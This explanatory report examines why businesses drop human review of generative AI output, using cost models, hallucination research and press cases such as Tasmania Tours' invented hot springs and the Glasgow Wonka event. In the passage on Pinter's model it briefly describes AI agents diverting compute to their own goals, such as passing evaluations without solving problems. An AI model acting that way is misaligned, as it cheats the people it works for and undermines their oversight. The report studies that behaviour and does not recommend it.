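# Cost pressure and the removal of human review from generative AI pipelines

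## What is human review in an AI pipeline, and how does it go missing?

A business can use generative AI to write a product page, draw a poster, draft a court filing or reply to a customer, and can release the result seconds later. Human review is the step in which a person with the power to stop or correct an AI output examines it. Some businesses review all of their output, some review part of it, and some review none. Cost is an obvious possible reason to skip review, because when AI writes the text for pennies, the reviewer's wages may become most of the expense.

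A pipeline is the sequence of steps that starts with a request to an AI system and ends when the output reaches a reader, court or customer. The deployer is the person or business that puts the system to use. If a florist writes adverts with ChatGPT, the deployer is the florist rather than OpenAI, which built ChatGPT.

The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" in nearly the same sense. The definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers any person or body using an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The European Commission (2026) clarifies the definition in its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules. A deployer needs no technical control over the system, so long as it decides what the system is for and how to use it. It remains the deployer when a freelancer runs the system on its behalf and under its control. But a company that commissions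 an advertising agency, with no say in whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. So a business can pay for an AI-made advert, run it under its own name without looking at it, and still fall outside the definition.

### One pipeline, step by step

A hypothetical plant nursery with an owner and one assistant emails a newsletter to 4,000 customers every week. This week's subject is houseplants for homes with cats.

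The owner asks a chatbot for 600 words, in a friendly tone, on ten plants that are safe around cats. An error is easiest to prevent at this stage. She could paste in a vet's list and tell the system to use no other plants, but she doesn't. The draft comes back in seconds, with no person involved. It includes the Easter lily, which can kill a cat, and credits the list to a veterinary leaflet that does not exist.

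The assistant edits the draft by shortening the introduction, fixing a heading and adding prices. He is the first person who can catch the lily, but only if he checks the ten names against an outside source. Rereading the draft won't help, because nothing in it looks wrong.

The owner then approves the newsletter. She can hold it back, so her approval is human review if she examines what it says. If she just opens the file, sees that it resembles last week's and clicks, the nursery has an approval step but no review. The newsletter goes out on Thursday at nine. If a person sends it, that person can check it once more, but if the mailing program sends it on a schedule, the last chance to check it is on Wednesday.

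On Friday a customer writes that her cat is at the vet's. From this point on, a person can only limit the harm. The owner can take down the web version and email a warning, but 4,000 copies have already gone out and she cannot tell who has acted on them.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines offer a test of which of these steps count as human review, though they define it only to decide when a publisher may leave the AI label off text about matters of public interest. Review there means "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and an editorial policy that exists only on paper do not qualify. By that standard, the assistant's edit was not review. The Commission also treats any substantive AI change after sign-off as cancelling the earlier review. If the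 assistant asks the chatbot to shorten the approved newsletter for phone screens, the result is a new AI draft that nobody has read.

### Why nothing in the text looks wrong

The misplaced lily and the imaginary leaflet are hallucinations, false content that an AI system presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace them to the way developers train and grade language models. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors after the first stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give a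 point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can expect a higher score if it guesses. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

That was in May 2025, and models have improved since. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on who answers for AI errors, accepts that hallucination rates fall from release to release, but cites two mathematical results to argue that waiting for better models will not eliminate the problem. Its more useful observation for a reviewer is that a model may hedge on a well-supported claim and confidently assert an unsupported one, so the tone of a sentence does not show whether the claim is supported.

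*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users and found that 58% of those who had encountered hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign. That sign helps when an answer contradicts itself or common sense, but it doesn't help a reader notice one wrong plant in an otherwise tidy paragraph.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested how well lay readers judge accuracy without outside help. They gave 81 people short passages on silk, matcha and quantum computing, some accurate and some containing fluent fabrications such as a "Hua Dynasty", and asked them to rate each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Without a label or other aid, the false passages averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant judged accuracy by "how the text was worded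 and flowed". The unlabelled true passages were all about quantum computing and the unlabelled false ones about silk or matcha, so the comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of topic. The researchers also excluded anyone with expert knowledge, so the results may not apply to reviewers who know the subject, such as a nursery owner reading about lilies.

Even people who know a subject can miss errors in it, though. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people reply "two", although many of them know the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports an experiment in which 98 students were given 20 doctored questions of this type and 20 sound ones, after a warning that some might be unanswerable. They answered the doctored questions as if they were sound 49% of the time. Ignorance explains part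 of that, since a separate group from the same student population could give the right names only about 70% of the time. Paying for correct answers in later experiments reduced the error only slightly, so lack of effort explains little of it. The wrong name does have to be closely related to the right one. In the original 1981-style version of the task, which Speckmann and Unkelbach describe, the error disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. Language models tend to make substitutions like Moses for Noah, because the way they are built makes their errors plausible. Text that is easy to read may make such errors harder to notice. *Is less readable liked better?* describes an experiment in which a hard-to-read font helped people notice the wrong name, but it also cites contrary findings.

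Long outputs are also harder to review. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that a person can sensibly oversee a tool that outputs a score, because they only have to decide whether the score fits the wider circumstances. A long written analysis instead replaces the reasoning the reviewer would have done, and the paper calls it incoherent to save time by automating that reasoning and still expect the safety of human judgement over it. That is a fair description of a fifty-page report, but it seems too strong for a newsletter, where somebody can look up ten plant names much faster than they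 can write 600 words.

### When a person looks, and at how much

A person can easily review one newsletter a week. But if the nursery also has AI write 200 plant-care pages a month and answer customers' questions overnight, the owner has to choose which outputs a person reviews.

In full pre-release review, a person examines every output before it is released. People often call this keeping a "human in the loop". It is the only arrangement that could stop every error, provided the reviewer can recognise them.

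Under sampling, a person reads some of the items and the rest go out unread. Suppose ten of the 200 pages contain a serious mistake and the assistant reads 20 pages at random. He has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one bad page, and on average nine of the ten still reach the public. Sampling mainly shows how bad the output is. It protects readers only if the nursery holds back the whole batch when the sample turns out badly.

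Escalation passes a case from the automated system to a person, either because the customer asks or because the case matches a set rule. The nursery's chatbot might forward any message containing the word "poisonous" to the owner's phone. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that a proper escalation path specifies the triggers, the people responsible and the response times. Even then, escalation covers only cases that match a rule or that a customer raises. If a customer asks whether lilies are "OK with kittens" and the chatbot wrongly says yes, the question doesn't trigger the rule and the customer has no reason to ask for a human.

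Correcting an error after release depends on somebody noticing it, usually an outsider, and on the business reading its complaints. This can work well for a wrong opening time, but it helps the cat much less.

A business can combine these according to risk. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes such a scheme for software that AI agents write. For the most consequential work, a person approves the approach before the AI generates anything and later authorises the release. In the middle tier, a person approves only the release. Low-risk code is released automatically and monitored afterwards, with a person called in for exceptions. The nursery could do something similar informally by reading every page that mentions pets or children and checking a sample of those about watering.

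### Four ways review goes missing

Sometimes human review is missing because nobody ever set it up. Suppose a bakery switches on a chatbot that answers allergy questions, and no one on staff ever reads the replies. The bakery had no reviewer to dismiss, and perhaps never decided to do without one. This is more likely in live chat, because customers expect an answer at once and a reviewer would make them wait.

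Sometimes an organization had human review and cut it. For example, a local magazine lets its copy editor go and publishes AI drafts straight from the shared folder. Of the four ways review goes missing, this one leaves the clearest evidence about motive, because somebody decided to end an existing job or budget line.

Human review can also go missing because each party assumes that another is responsible for it. For example, a hotel prints an AI-written town guide because it believes the agency checked the text, while the agency believes the hotel will. Long supply chains make this mistake easy. Chaturvedi and colleagues find that no single actor in a typical deployment has a complete view of the system, and that the literature often calls for human oversight without stating which human reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. A contract that promises "human-checked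 content" can omit the same details. Cost may play only a small part here, since both firms might have been willing to pay for a check had either known it was missing.

The last way is the hardest to see from outside, because review still exists in name. A clerk with one hour to approve forty AI-drafted letters, for example, may approve them all without checking them properly. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish "ceremonial" review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. They report repeated warnings that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough. Tate and Yang write in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to correct. By their account, the creator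 of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but now the reviewer does more than 80%. Some reviewers cope by letting problems through.

Managers can encourage cursory review without ordering it. BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2025) observes that careful review reduces the efficiency gains a company expects, so staff who fear being the bottleneck may check only cursorily. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, adds to the problem. Most of this evidence is testimony. Tate and Yang draw on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, and BCG is a consultancy writing for executives. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that researchers have tested oversight mostly in simulated conditions. The mechanism is plausible, but none of these accounts includes a count of how often it happens.

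### What is different about a small operator

Tate and Yang's overloaded experts work in organisations that have expert reviewers, but a small business may have no editor or compliance staff to check a draft. Chaturvedi and colleagues list separate actors in an AI deployment, including the developer who designs the prompts, the organisation that sets review duties and the professional who signs off, but at the nursery the owner fills all of these roles.

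*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the strain on users who are trying to get a task done and must also oversee the system doing it. They click through so many approval requests that they stop paying attention, which the literature calls "approval fatigue". The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, but the same conflict of roles arises with simpler tools when the person who most wants the newsletter out on time is also the only one who can delay it.

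Small operators also buy much of what they publish from freelancers, agencies and stock suppliers, and may not know which of it came from an AI system. When margins are thin, checking it themselves takes owners away from selling, and they may not have the money to pay someone else to do it.

A small business's size makes a missing check more likely in some respects but easier to restore in others. The owner knows her stock, and she produces so little text that she could conceivably read all of it. Complaints reach someone who can fix the page that afternoon. A large firm with proper review staff can still generate more text than they could ever read.

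### Carelessness and fraud

Some publishers post false pages deliberately. Someone who invents a nursery, fills its website with AI pictures of rare orchids and keeps customers' deposits has committed fraud. A careless deployer publishes a falsehood without knowing it, because they didn't check. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the publisher would have corrected the error if someone had pointed it out before publication, as a careless deployer would and a fraudster would not.

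The subject here is careless deployment. A missing check helps to explain the lily, and restoring the check might have prevented it. A missing check doesn't explain the orchids, because the person who could review them wants the lie to go out.

The victim may see no difference between carelessness and intent to deceive, and some rules don't distinguish them either. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether a realistic AI image counts as a deep fake depends on how it would appear to its audience, even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone. Intent is also hard to judge from the published page alone. The deployer's response to the first complaint is often better evidence. An owner who learns about the lily but leaves the page up because it sells lilies can no longer claim carelessness.

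## When does skipping the check save money?

Suppose the nursery's assistant needs 40 minutes to check each of the 200 monthly plant-care pages against outside sources. At $30 an hour, checking costs $20 a page, or $4,000 a month. The $20 is the verification cost, the time and money needed to find out whether one AI output is right. The owner can save the full $4,000 by publishing the pages unread. Whether she ends up better off depends on how often the pages are wrong and who pays when they are.

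### The break-even rule

A check saves the nursery money only if the page contains a serious error, the assistant notices it, and the error would have cost the nursery something. Review therefore pays the deployer when

error rate × share of errors caught × deployer's own loss per error > cost of one check

The same rule follows from a model of research papers in *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle 2026). A reader who trusts a paper without checking it gains if it is right and suffers damage if it is wrong. A reader who checks it first pays for the check and avoids the share of the damage that the check catches. Both gain the same amount from a correct paper, so the choice depends only on the cost of the check and the damage it is expected to prevent.

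Suppose 5% of the nursery's pages contain a serious error, the assistant catches 80% of them, and each published error costs the nursery $300 in refunds and lost business. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.80 × $300, or $12. The owner would pay $20 to avoid an average loss of $12, so she skips the check and saves $1,600 a month.

If each error also costs her customers $700, mostly in vet's bills, that $700 is the external loss, the harm that falls on people other than the deployer. When both losses are counted, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.80 × $1,000, or $40, twice its cost. Over a month, the assistant would stop eight of the ten bad pages and prevent $8,000 of harm for $4,000, but only $2,400 of that harm would have fallen on the nursery.

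| Error rate | Value of a $20 check to the nursery | Value to everyone together | What the owner does | What costs least overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.80 | $16 | Skips | Skipping |
| 5% | $12 | $40 | Skips | Checking |
| 10% | $24 | $80 | Checks | Checking |

The owner's interest and the general interest conflict only when the error rate is between 2.5% and 8.3%. Above 8.3%, she checks for her own sake, and below 2.5%, the check costs more than all the harm it would prevent. If AI models improve steadily, she stops checking once errors fall to 8.3%, long before stopping makes sense for her and her customers together.

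At a 2% error rate, skipping the checks is efficient in the economist's sense because it leaves the nursery and its customers richer as a group, even though the customers lose money. With four bad pages a month, skipping saves the nursery $3,040 after its own extra losses and costs customers $2,240. The owner could compensate them in full and keep $800, but the efficiency calculation doesn't depend on her doing so.

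When a check is skipped, other people may end up doing it, and their time is part of the external loss. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, cites the case of cURL, an open-source data transfer tool with a reward program for reporting security flaws. In 2025 about a fifth of the reports were AI-generated, and the share of all reports that were valid fell to roughly 5%. People who sent reports without testing them saved some time, but the maintainers then had to do the testing. The same can happen with the nursery's pages. One check before release takes 40 minutes, but if 100 readers each spend two minutes looking up a plant, that adds up to more than three hours.

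### How large is the deployer's own loss?

The $300 depends on the trade as well as the error. Cao compares several fields using a similar rule, in which inspection pays if its reliability times the difference in quality at stake exceeds its cost. In medicine, the danger to patients is large enough that physicians still review AI-drafted discharge summaries. In law, court sanctions add to the cost of filing a false citation. Cao writes that attorneys therefore now check AI-generated briefs before filing, but gives no figures for how many do. Online platforms mostly pay for clicks and watch time, regardless of who or what made the item, so a publisher there may lose very little by being wrong.

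Cao's rule is about distinguishing work that took years of human learning from cheap imitations, so even an accurate AI-written page would count as an imitation to detect. The comparison between trades also applies to checking for errors, but the paper's larger argument, that skilled producers will leave the market, is about a different problem.

An owner can also misjudge her own loss. Suppose 99 of every 100 errors cost the nursery $50 each and the other leads to a legal claim that costs $25,050. The average is still $300 per error. But at ten bad pages a month, such a claim arises about once in ten months, and an owner who has seen only the $50 errors will value a check at $2. If the nursery couldn't pay the claim (lawyers call such a business judgment-proof), she has even less reason to count it.

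The average also combines pages with very different error costs. Suppose 20 of the 200 pages mention pets, and an error on one of these costs the nursery $2,100, while an error on any other page costs $100. The overall average is again $300, but a check is worth $84 on a pet page and $4 on any other page. Checking only the 20 pet pages costs $400 a month and saves the nursery $1,680. An owner who drops all review because it loses money on the average page may therefore be giving up a profitable check. This assumes she can identify the risky pages beforehand. Only measurement can show how far such sorting reduces the review burden, the share of output that a person must still check.

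Kuhle's readers can ignore a paper as well as check or trust it, and an owner can similarly choose to publish nothing. An unchecked page costs the nursery an average of $15 (5% of $300). If a sound page brings in only $10 of extra business, the nursery loses money on it, with or without the check. Some businesses that think they can't afford to check their AI text may be publishing text that isn't worth having.

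The rule leaves out the cost of fixing the errors a reviewer catches and the cost of wrongly rejecting good pages. It also requires the owner to know her error rate, which she could learn only by checking a fair number of pages.

### Why people may hand over a whole task at once

The nursery owner has already decided to use AI and now has to decide only whether to check its work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who makes both decisions together. The worker chooses how much of the work to delegate to AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it), and how much effort to put into checking the result, also from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The worker gains if the task succeeds and loses if it fails, and writing, checking and redoing all take effort.

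Huang and colleagues call the net benefit of checking the verification surplus. In slightly simplified notation, for checking effort s, it is

surplus = (1 − p) × [(b + l) × q − C] × φ(s) − c(s)

Here p is the AI's chance of getting the task right, so 1 − p is the error rate. The worker catches a share φ(s) of the errors, and c(s) is the cost of the effort. The square bracket replaces the deployer's loss per error. It adds the worker's gain from success (b) to the loss from failure (l), multiplies the sum by the chance that the redone work is right (q), and subtracts the cost of doing the task by hand (C). This is the break-even rule again, except that repairs now cost something and can fail, and the worker can choose how much to check.

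In the paper's default example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. Checking the AI's output with effort s reduces the worker's payoff by s, and doing the task by hand reduces it by 5 × (1 − β), where β is the worker's execution efficiency. Checking catches a share of the AI's errors equal to 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's verification reliability. Both β and α vary from worker to worker.

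For a worker with an execution efficiency of 0.5, doing the task by hand costs 2.5. The square bracket is then 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8, and multiplying this by the AI's 35% error rate gives 2.8. When the worker starts to check, the share of errors caught rises at a rate of 2α per unit of effort, so checking initially gains 2.8 × 2α, or 5.6α, per unit and costs 1. Starting to check is therefore worthwhile only if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. Each further bit of effort catches fewer errors than the one before, so if α is below 0.18, no amount of checking is worthwhile and this worker does none.

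The worker still delegates. Doing the task by hand has an average payoff of 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2, while using unchecked AI output has an average payoff of 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. The employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure, and deducts only 30% of the worker's effort. The same switch therefore lowers the employer's payoff from 6.75 to 4.9. The worker knows exactly how often the AI is wrong, and not checking is still the worker's best choice, so the result doesn't depend on laziness or on anyone being fooled by fluent text.

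Delegation jumps at a worker reliability of 0.18, while checking effort rises smoothly from zero. A worker with a reliability of 0.2 catches only about 6% of the AI's errors, compared with about 40% at 0.5. Delegation jumps because the payoff in the model is linear in the amount of work delegated. If delegating a tenth of the work beats doing it all by hand, delegating all of it gains ten times as much, so delegating only part of it is never the best choice.

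Workers who are poor at checking do everything by hand if their execution efficiency is above 0.72. Below that, they hand everything over to the AI and check none of it. The employer's payoff is about 7.1 from a worker at 0.73 but only 4.9 from a worker at 0.71.

A better AI system can make this worse. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, the switching point moves from 0.72 to 0.86. A worker with an efficiency of 0.8 who is poor at checking now delegates too, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2, because 70% is still below the 75% that the worker managed by hand. Huang and colleagues also consider a limit on the worker's time or attention. When time is short, some workers who would have done the job themselves can't, and those who are poor at checking shift towards delegating without checking. This is the closest the paper comes to cost pressure in a small business.

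The switch is sudden because the model is linear in the amount of work delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a small cost that grows faster than that amount, some workers delegate only part of their work, and the switch becomes gradual. Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes it more gradual. The employer still bears a loss in both cases.

That loss arises because the worker and the employer want different things. In the model, access to AI cannot make the business worse off if their interests coincide, as they do when the owner does the work herself. For a one-person nursery, the customer is the closer parallel to the employer, because the customer has a stake in accuracy that the owner doesn't fully share.

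Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data from one clinician who read 38 patients' scans, but they have not tested whether people behave as the model describes. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases alone and in 39.5% with AI help, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. They present the fit as an illustration. It assumes that the clinician chose rationally, so it can't also be evidence of that.

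### Does cheaper writing drive out checking?

A broader forecast comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, whose title refers to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. They argue that AI makes work cheaper to produce much faster than people can make it cheaper to check. In the simple version of their model, doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task. The cost of checking it is

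expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

and computing power appears nowhere in that formula. A programmer learns within moments whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a decision was sound. Checking the second kind of work is expensive even if the expert spends few hours on it, because an error can sit undetected all that time.

A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the human wage, and has a person check the result when checking costs no more than its "verification budget", the most it is willing to pay for safety. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm can gain by releasing unchecked work in this zone if its own loss from failure is smaller than the cost of checking and other people bear the rest of the loss. The nursery,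 with its $300 and $700, is in this position. Liability or insurance could raise the budget by making the firm pay for more of the harm.

They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff become experts by doing the routine work that firms are automating, and the experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. Firms may turn to AI checkers, but a checker built like the model that wrote the text is likely to miss the same errors.

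If the error rate and the losses stay the same, cheaper writing doesn't change whether a check saves money, because the break-even rule doesn't include the cost of writing. A check that is worth $12 today was worth $12 when a freelancer wrote the page. The forecast still sounds right for a business like the nursery because cheaper writing makes the check a larger share of the bill. If a freelancer used to charge $50 for a page and a check cost $20, the check was 29% of the bill. With AI writing the page for $1, it is 95%, and an owner looking for savings will notice it.

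Kuhle describes one way this can happen, in which people write more but the time available for checking stays the same. Suppose the assistant can spare 20 hours a month, enough to check 30 pages. At 30 pages a month he checks everything, at 200 he checks 15%, and at 1,000 he checks 3%. Once there are more than 30 pages, checking one means leaving another unread, in addition to paying his wages. In Kuhle's model, readers short of time stop checking authors they already trust and stop reading authors they have never heard of. The share of papers that anyone checks in the model approaches zero as the cost of writing approaches zero.

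The reverse can also happen. Readers check papers from a wider range of authors if the attention needed per check falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing. In one of Kuhle's examples, readers start with too little time to check every paper, but can check them all once writing costs have halved and the attention needed per check has fallen to a quarter. Catalini and colleagues allow for something similar by proposing better monitoring tools and simulated practice for experts, but their pessimism depends on such improvements lagging behind. Neither paper measures which cost is falling faster. Kuhle uses no data, and Catalini and colleagues assume the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power instead of deriving or estimating them.

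There is some evidence that overloaded reviewers miss things. Cao cites a field report on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, which found at least 50 papers with fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Any one reference would have been easy to look up, and Cao blames the volume. That may be right, but the reviewers also had little to lose personally if a citation was false, and the break-even rule predicts weak checking in that case even when reviewers have plenty of time.

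The assumption that attention is in fixed supply suits an academic field better than a shop. A nursery can pay someone $30 an hour to do more checks, and then the thousandth check costs about as much as the first. But if only the owner knows enough to do the checking, the time available for it is limited.

### Do owners always buy too little checking?

Some of the loss from errors falls outside the business, which suggests that businesses will tend to check too little. Catalini and colleagues expect this across the whole economy. The nursery at a 2% error rate is an exception. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds another that comes from wages.

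In this model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and an agent may divert some of it from the owner's work to a goal of its own, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. Diversion across the economy raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms. Owners can pay for verification, which here means weakening the agent's incentive to divert, not having a person read the output before it goes out.

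If every firm buys more of this verification and keeps the same AI capacity, agents do more useful work. Useful AI work and human labour complement each other, so firms want to hire more people. Because the supply of labour is fixed, wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, and since the agents care partly about profit, some of their temptation to divert comes back. The firms get less from the extra verification than they expected, and people are not necessarily better off.

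The result changes if firms pay for verification by buying less AI capacity. Pinter finds that if all firms together shift a little spending from capacity to verification, they can reduce diversion and the shared risk without sacrificing useful production. So whether more spending on verification is an improvement depends on what firms give up to pay for it, and the model doesn't show that owners generally buy the right amount.

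Little of this applies to one small deployer. The nursery won't change wages in the wider economy by giving its assistant more hours. For a business of that size, a low error rate or an expensive check is a much better reason to think that skipping review does no overall harm. The model's numbers are also tentative. Pinter got them by asking AI models for plausible values, and the twelve sets of central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity. Pinter suggests next estimating the model from data on how much capacity agents divert.

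## What happened when event and tour operators published unchecked AI material?

The nursery's owner can compare the cost of a check with the loss it would prevent. Press reports on a Tasmanian tour website, a children's event in Glasgow and a Halloween parade in Dublin give neither figure, but they include interviews with the operators and with people who had to deal with the results. Readers can work out from these interviews who made the material, who could have stopped it and who bore the consequences of the mistakes.

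### Tasmania Tours and the missing hot springs

In July 2025 the website Tasmania Tours posted an AI-generated list of the seven best hot springs in Tasmania. One of them, Weldborough Hot Springs, does not exist. Weldborough is a former tin-mining town of 33 people on a freezing river. The list described its springs as "rich in therapeutic minerals", according to We Are Explorers, an Australian outdoor travel site. It also included Liawenee, a town famous for its cold, alongside the genuine thermal springs at Hastings. A mainland tourist could easily miss the problem, but anyone who knew Tasmania would probably have questioned the Liawenee entry.

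Australian Tours and Cruises, a company in New South Wales, runs the site and had outsourced its marketing to a firm that used AI. Ralphs (2026) reported for CNN, in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, that the owner, Scott Hennessey, normally reviews each post but was out of the country when this one appeared. So both the marketing firm and Hennessey could have caught the error. It is unclear from his published comments whether the firm had agreed to check any facts.

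The man who usually approved the website's posts said some went public "by mistake" while he was away, according to *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs). The website therefore did not require his approval before publishing. If it had, his trip would only have delayed the list.

His usual review may not have been thorough either. We Are Explorers describes the site as full of AI-generated text and images, many of which misrepresented the places they showed. Either many posts went out while he was away, or he approved some without checking their accuracy. The company has since removed all its AI content, presumably including posts he had approved.

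Much of the burden fell on Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel. She told Ralphs that the first calls about the springs came in September. Later she was getting about five a day, and at least two or three people were turning up at the hotel to look for the springs. Saueurs reports that a group of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to Weldborough to find them. The earliest press report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* (2026) dates from 21 January 2026, about four months after Probert's first calls. The owner of a real hot spring would probably have complained about a wrong listing much sooner, but these springs were invented and had no owner, so the problem was noticed by Probert, who had no connection to the tour company.

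The visitors lost some time and petrol. Publishing unchecked AI material could cause more serious harm, since Tasmania also has remote walks without phone coverage. Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher at Southern Cross University, told Ralphs that she had often seen AI give the wrong length, difficulty or weather for day walks. She also said research suggests 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes, though that figure doesn't measure how serious they are.

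Hennessey's company also suffered, telling CNN that the online abuse and damage to its reputation had been "absolutely soul-destroying". This resembles the rare, expensive error that the nursery's owner is likely to leave out of her estimate. Hennessey knew, at least afterwards, that ordinary errors were common. The New Daily's *Tourists flock to Tasmanian hot springs, only to find an AI hallucination* quotes him as saying that the AI content was sometimes "perfect and really good" and at other times completely wrong. If he already knew that in July, he had good reason to have everything checked before it was published.

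He said the company was trying to "compete with the big boys", which meant constantly refreshing its content, and that it lacked the "horsepower" to write enough itself. That commercial pressure explains why he bought AI-written articles, but not why nobody checked this one, which he attributed to his trip. Looking up seven place names on a map would have taken minutes. Cost may still explain why the company had no second reviewer to cover for him.

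Hennessey's own account is almost the only evidence for even that much. Probert said sympathetically that small businesses find it hard to keep everything up to date, but she had no special knowledge of his finances. We Are Explorers calls the parent company a "larger NSW business" with several booking websites, which is hard to reconcile with Hennessey's description of a married couple competing against big companies. But a couple with several websites to fill might be very short of time. The price of the marketing contract and the number of posts Hennessey had to read each month would be better evidence than either description.

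AI errors have misled other travellers, but not always because a business skipped a check. Saueurs mentions two travellers in Japan who were stranded on a mountain after ChatGPT gave them the wrong closing time for the ropeway. They had asked the chatbot themselves, so no business could have reviewed its answer. The AI Incident Database lists a case from June 2025 in which an elderly Malaysian couple travelled to a cable car that didn't exist after seeing it in a reportedly AI-generated video. That case is comparable to the one in Tasmania only if whoever made the video thought the cable car was real.

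### Willy's Chocolate Experience

In February 2024 the events company House of Illuminati charged families up to £35 a ticket for a Willy Wonka-style event in a Glasgow warehouse. The company's director, Billy Coull, had advertised it with AI-generated pictures of a world of sweets. Families found a mostly bare warehouse with a few props. The organisers closed the event within hours, after parents complained and police arrived.

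The script also appears to have come from an AI system. Paul Connell, a comedian hired to play Wonka, calls it 15 pages of "AI-generated gibberish" in The Independent's *Angry Oompa Loompas and no chocolate*. The script introduced a villain called the Unknown, "an evil chocolate maker who lives in the walls", who frightened the children. Connell got the part on a Thursday, rehearsed on Friday evening and performed on Saturday.

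Connell stayed up all night learning the script before he performed it. This wasn't human review, because he was a last-minute hire with no authority to withdraw the script. He saw that it was odd but assumed it would make sense once he saw the set. He began cutting lines only when props turned out to be missing. He was supposed to suck up the Unknown with a vacuum cleaner, for example, but the organisers didn't have one and told him to improvise.

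Coull could have reviewed the script before sending it out. At two minutes a page, that would have taken half an hour, and he might have removed the Unknown. But families would still have found a warehouse with no chocolate, where the staff had orders to give each child one jelly bean and a quarter of a cup of lemonade.

The pictures are harder to classify because an advert for a future event shows a plan, which nobody can check against the facts in the way that Hennessey could have looked up Weldborough. The organisers could have compared the pictures with what they had ordered and, by Friday evening, with the room itself. Connell raised the state of the room with them that evening and they still opened the next morning, so a reviewer would have told them something they already knew. A human illustrator's pictures would have misled families just as badly, and consumer law on misleading advertising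 applies whether or not an AI check was missing. AI probably did make it cheaper for the company to advertise a lavish set when it had hardly any scenery.

Coull's explanation to STV News was that some holographic paper had arrived late. STV News' *Mum with terminal cancer still fighting for viral Wonka experience refund* reports that the company later blamed suppliers and said it should have cancelled the event. Coull also denied intending to deceive anyone.

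An earlier episode suggests that he could overpromise without AI. In 2021 a community organisation he led advertised a £95-a-head gala with the television stylist Gok Wan. The gala never took place, and Third Force News' *TFN lifts the lid on Wonka farce charity chief* reports that Wan's representatives said they knew nothing about it.

Customers and actors bore much of the loss. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Willy Wonka experience creator apologizes after failed event* reports that Coull promised to refund all 850 transactions. If each was for one £35 ticket, the total would be £29,750, though some tickets may have cost less and some families paid for several. After 18 days some customers were still waiting for refunds, according to The Independent's *Willy Wonka experience organisers ‘truly sorry for the mess’*. The company told them to try their banks. One customer's bank asked for a reference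 number for her £56 refund, but she said the organisers hadn't replied to her request for it. Another Wonka actor, Michael Archibald, said that he and the other men received £250 of a promised £500, and the women £200.

House of Illuminati was less than a year old and had published no accounts, so ticket buyers couldn't have judged whether it had the assets to pay refunds. Coull was later convicted of unrelated offences. BBC News' *Wonka experience creator put on sex offenders list* reports that in November 2024 a court put him on the sex offenders register for sending a woman explicit pictures and messages, and ordered 120 hours of unpaid work. A sheriff later admonished him for failing to notify the police of his registration in time, according to STV News' *Creator of Willy Wonka experience in court over sex offender register requirements* (2025).

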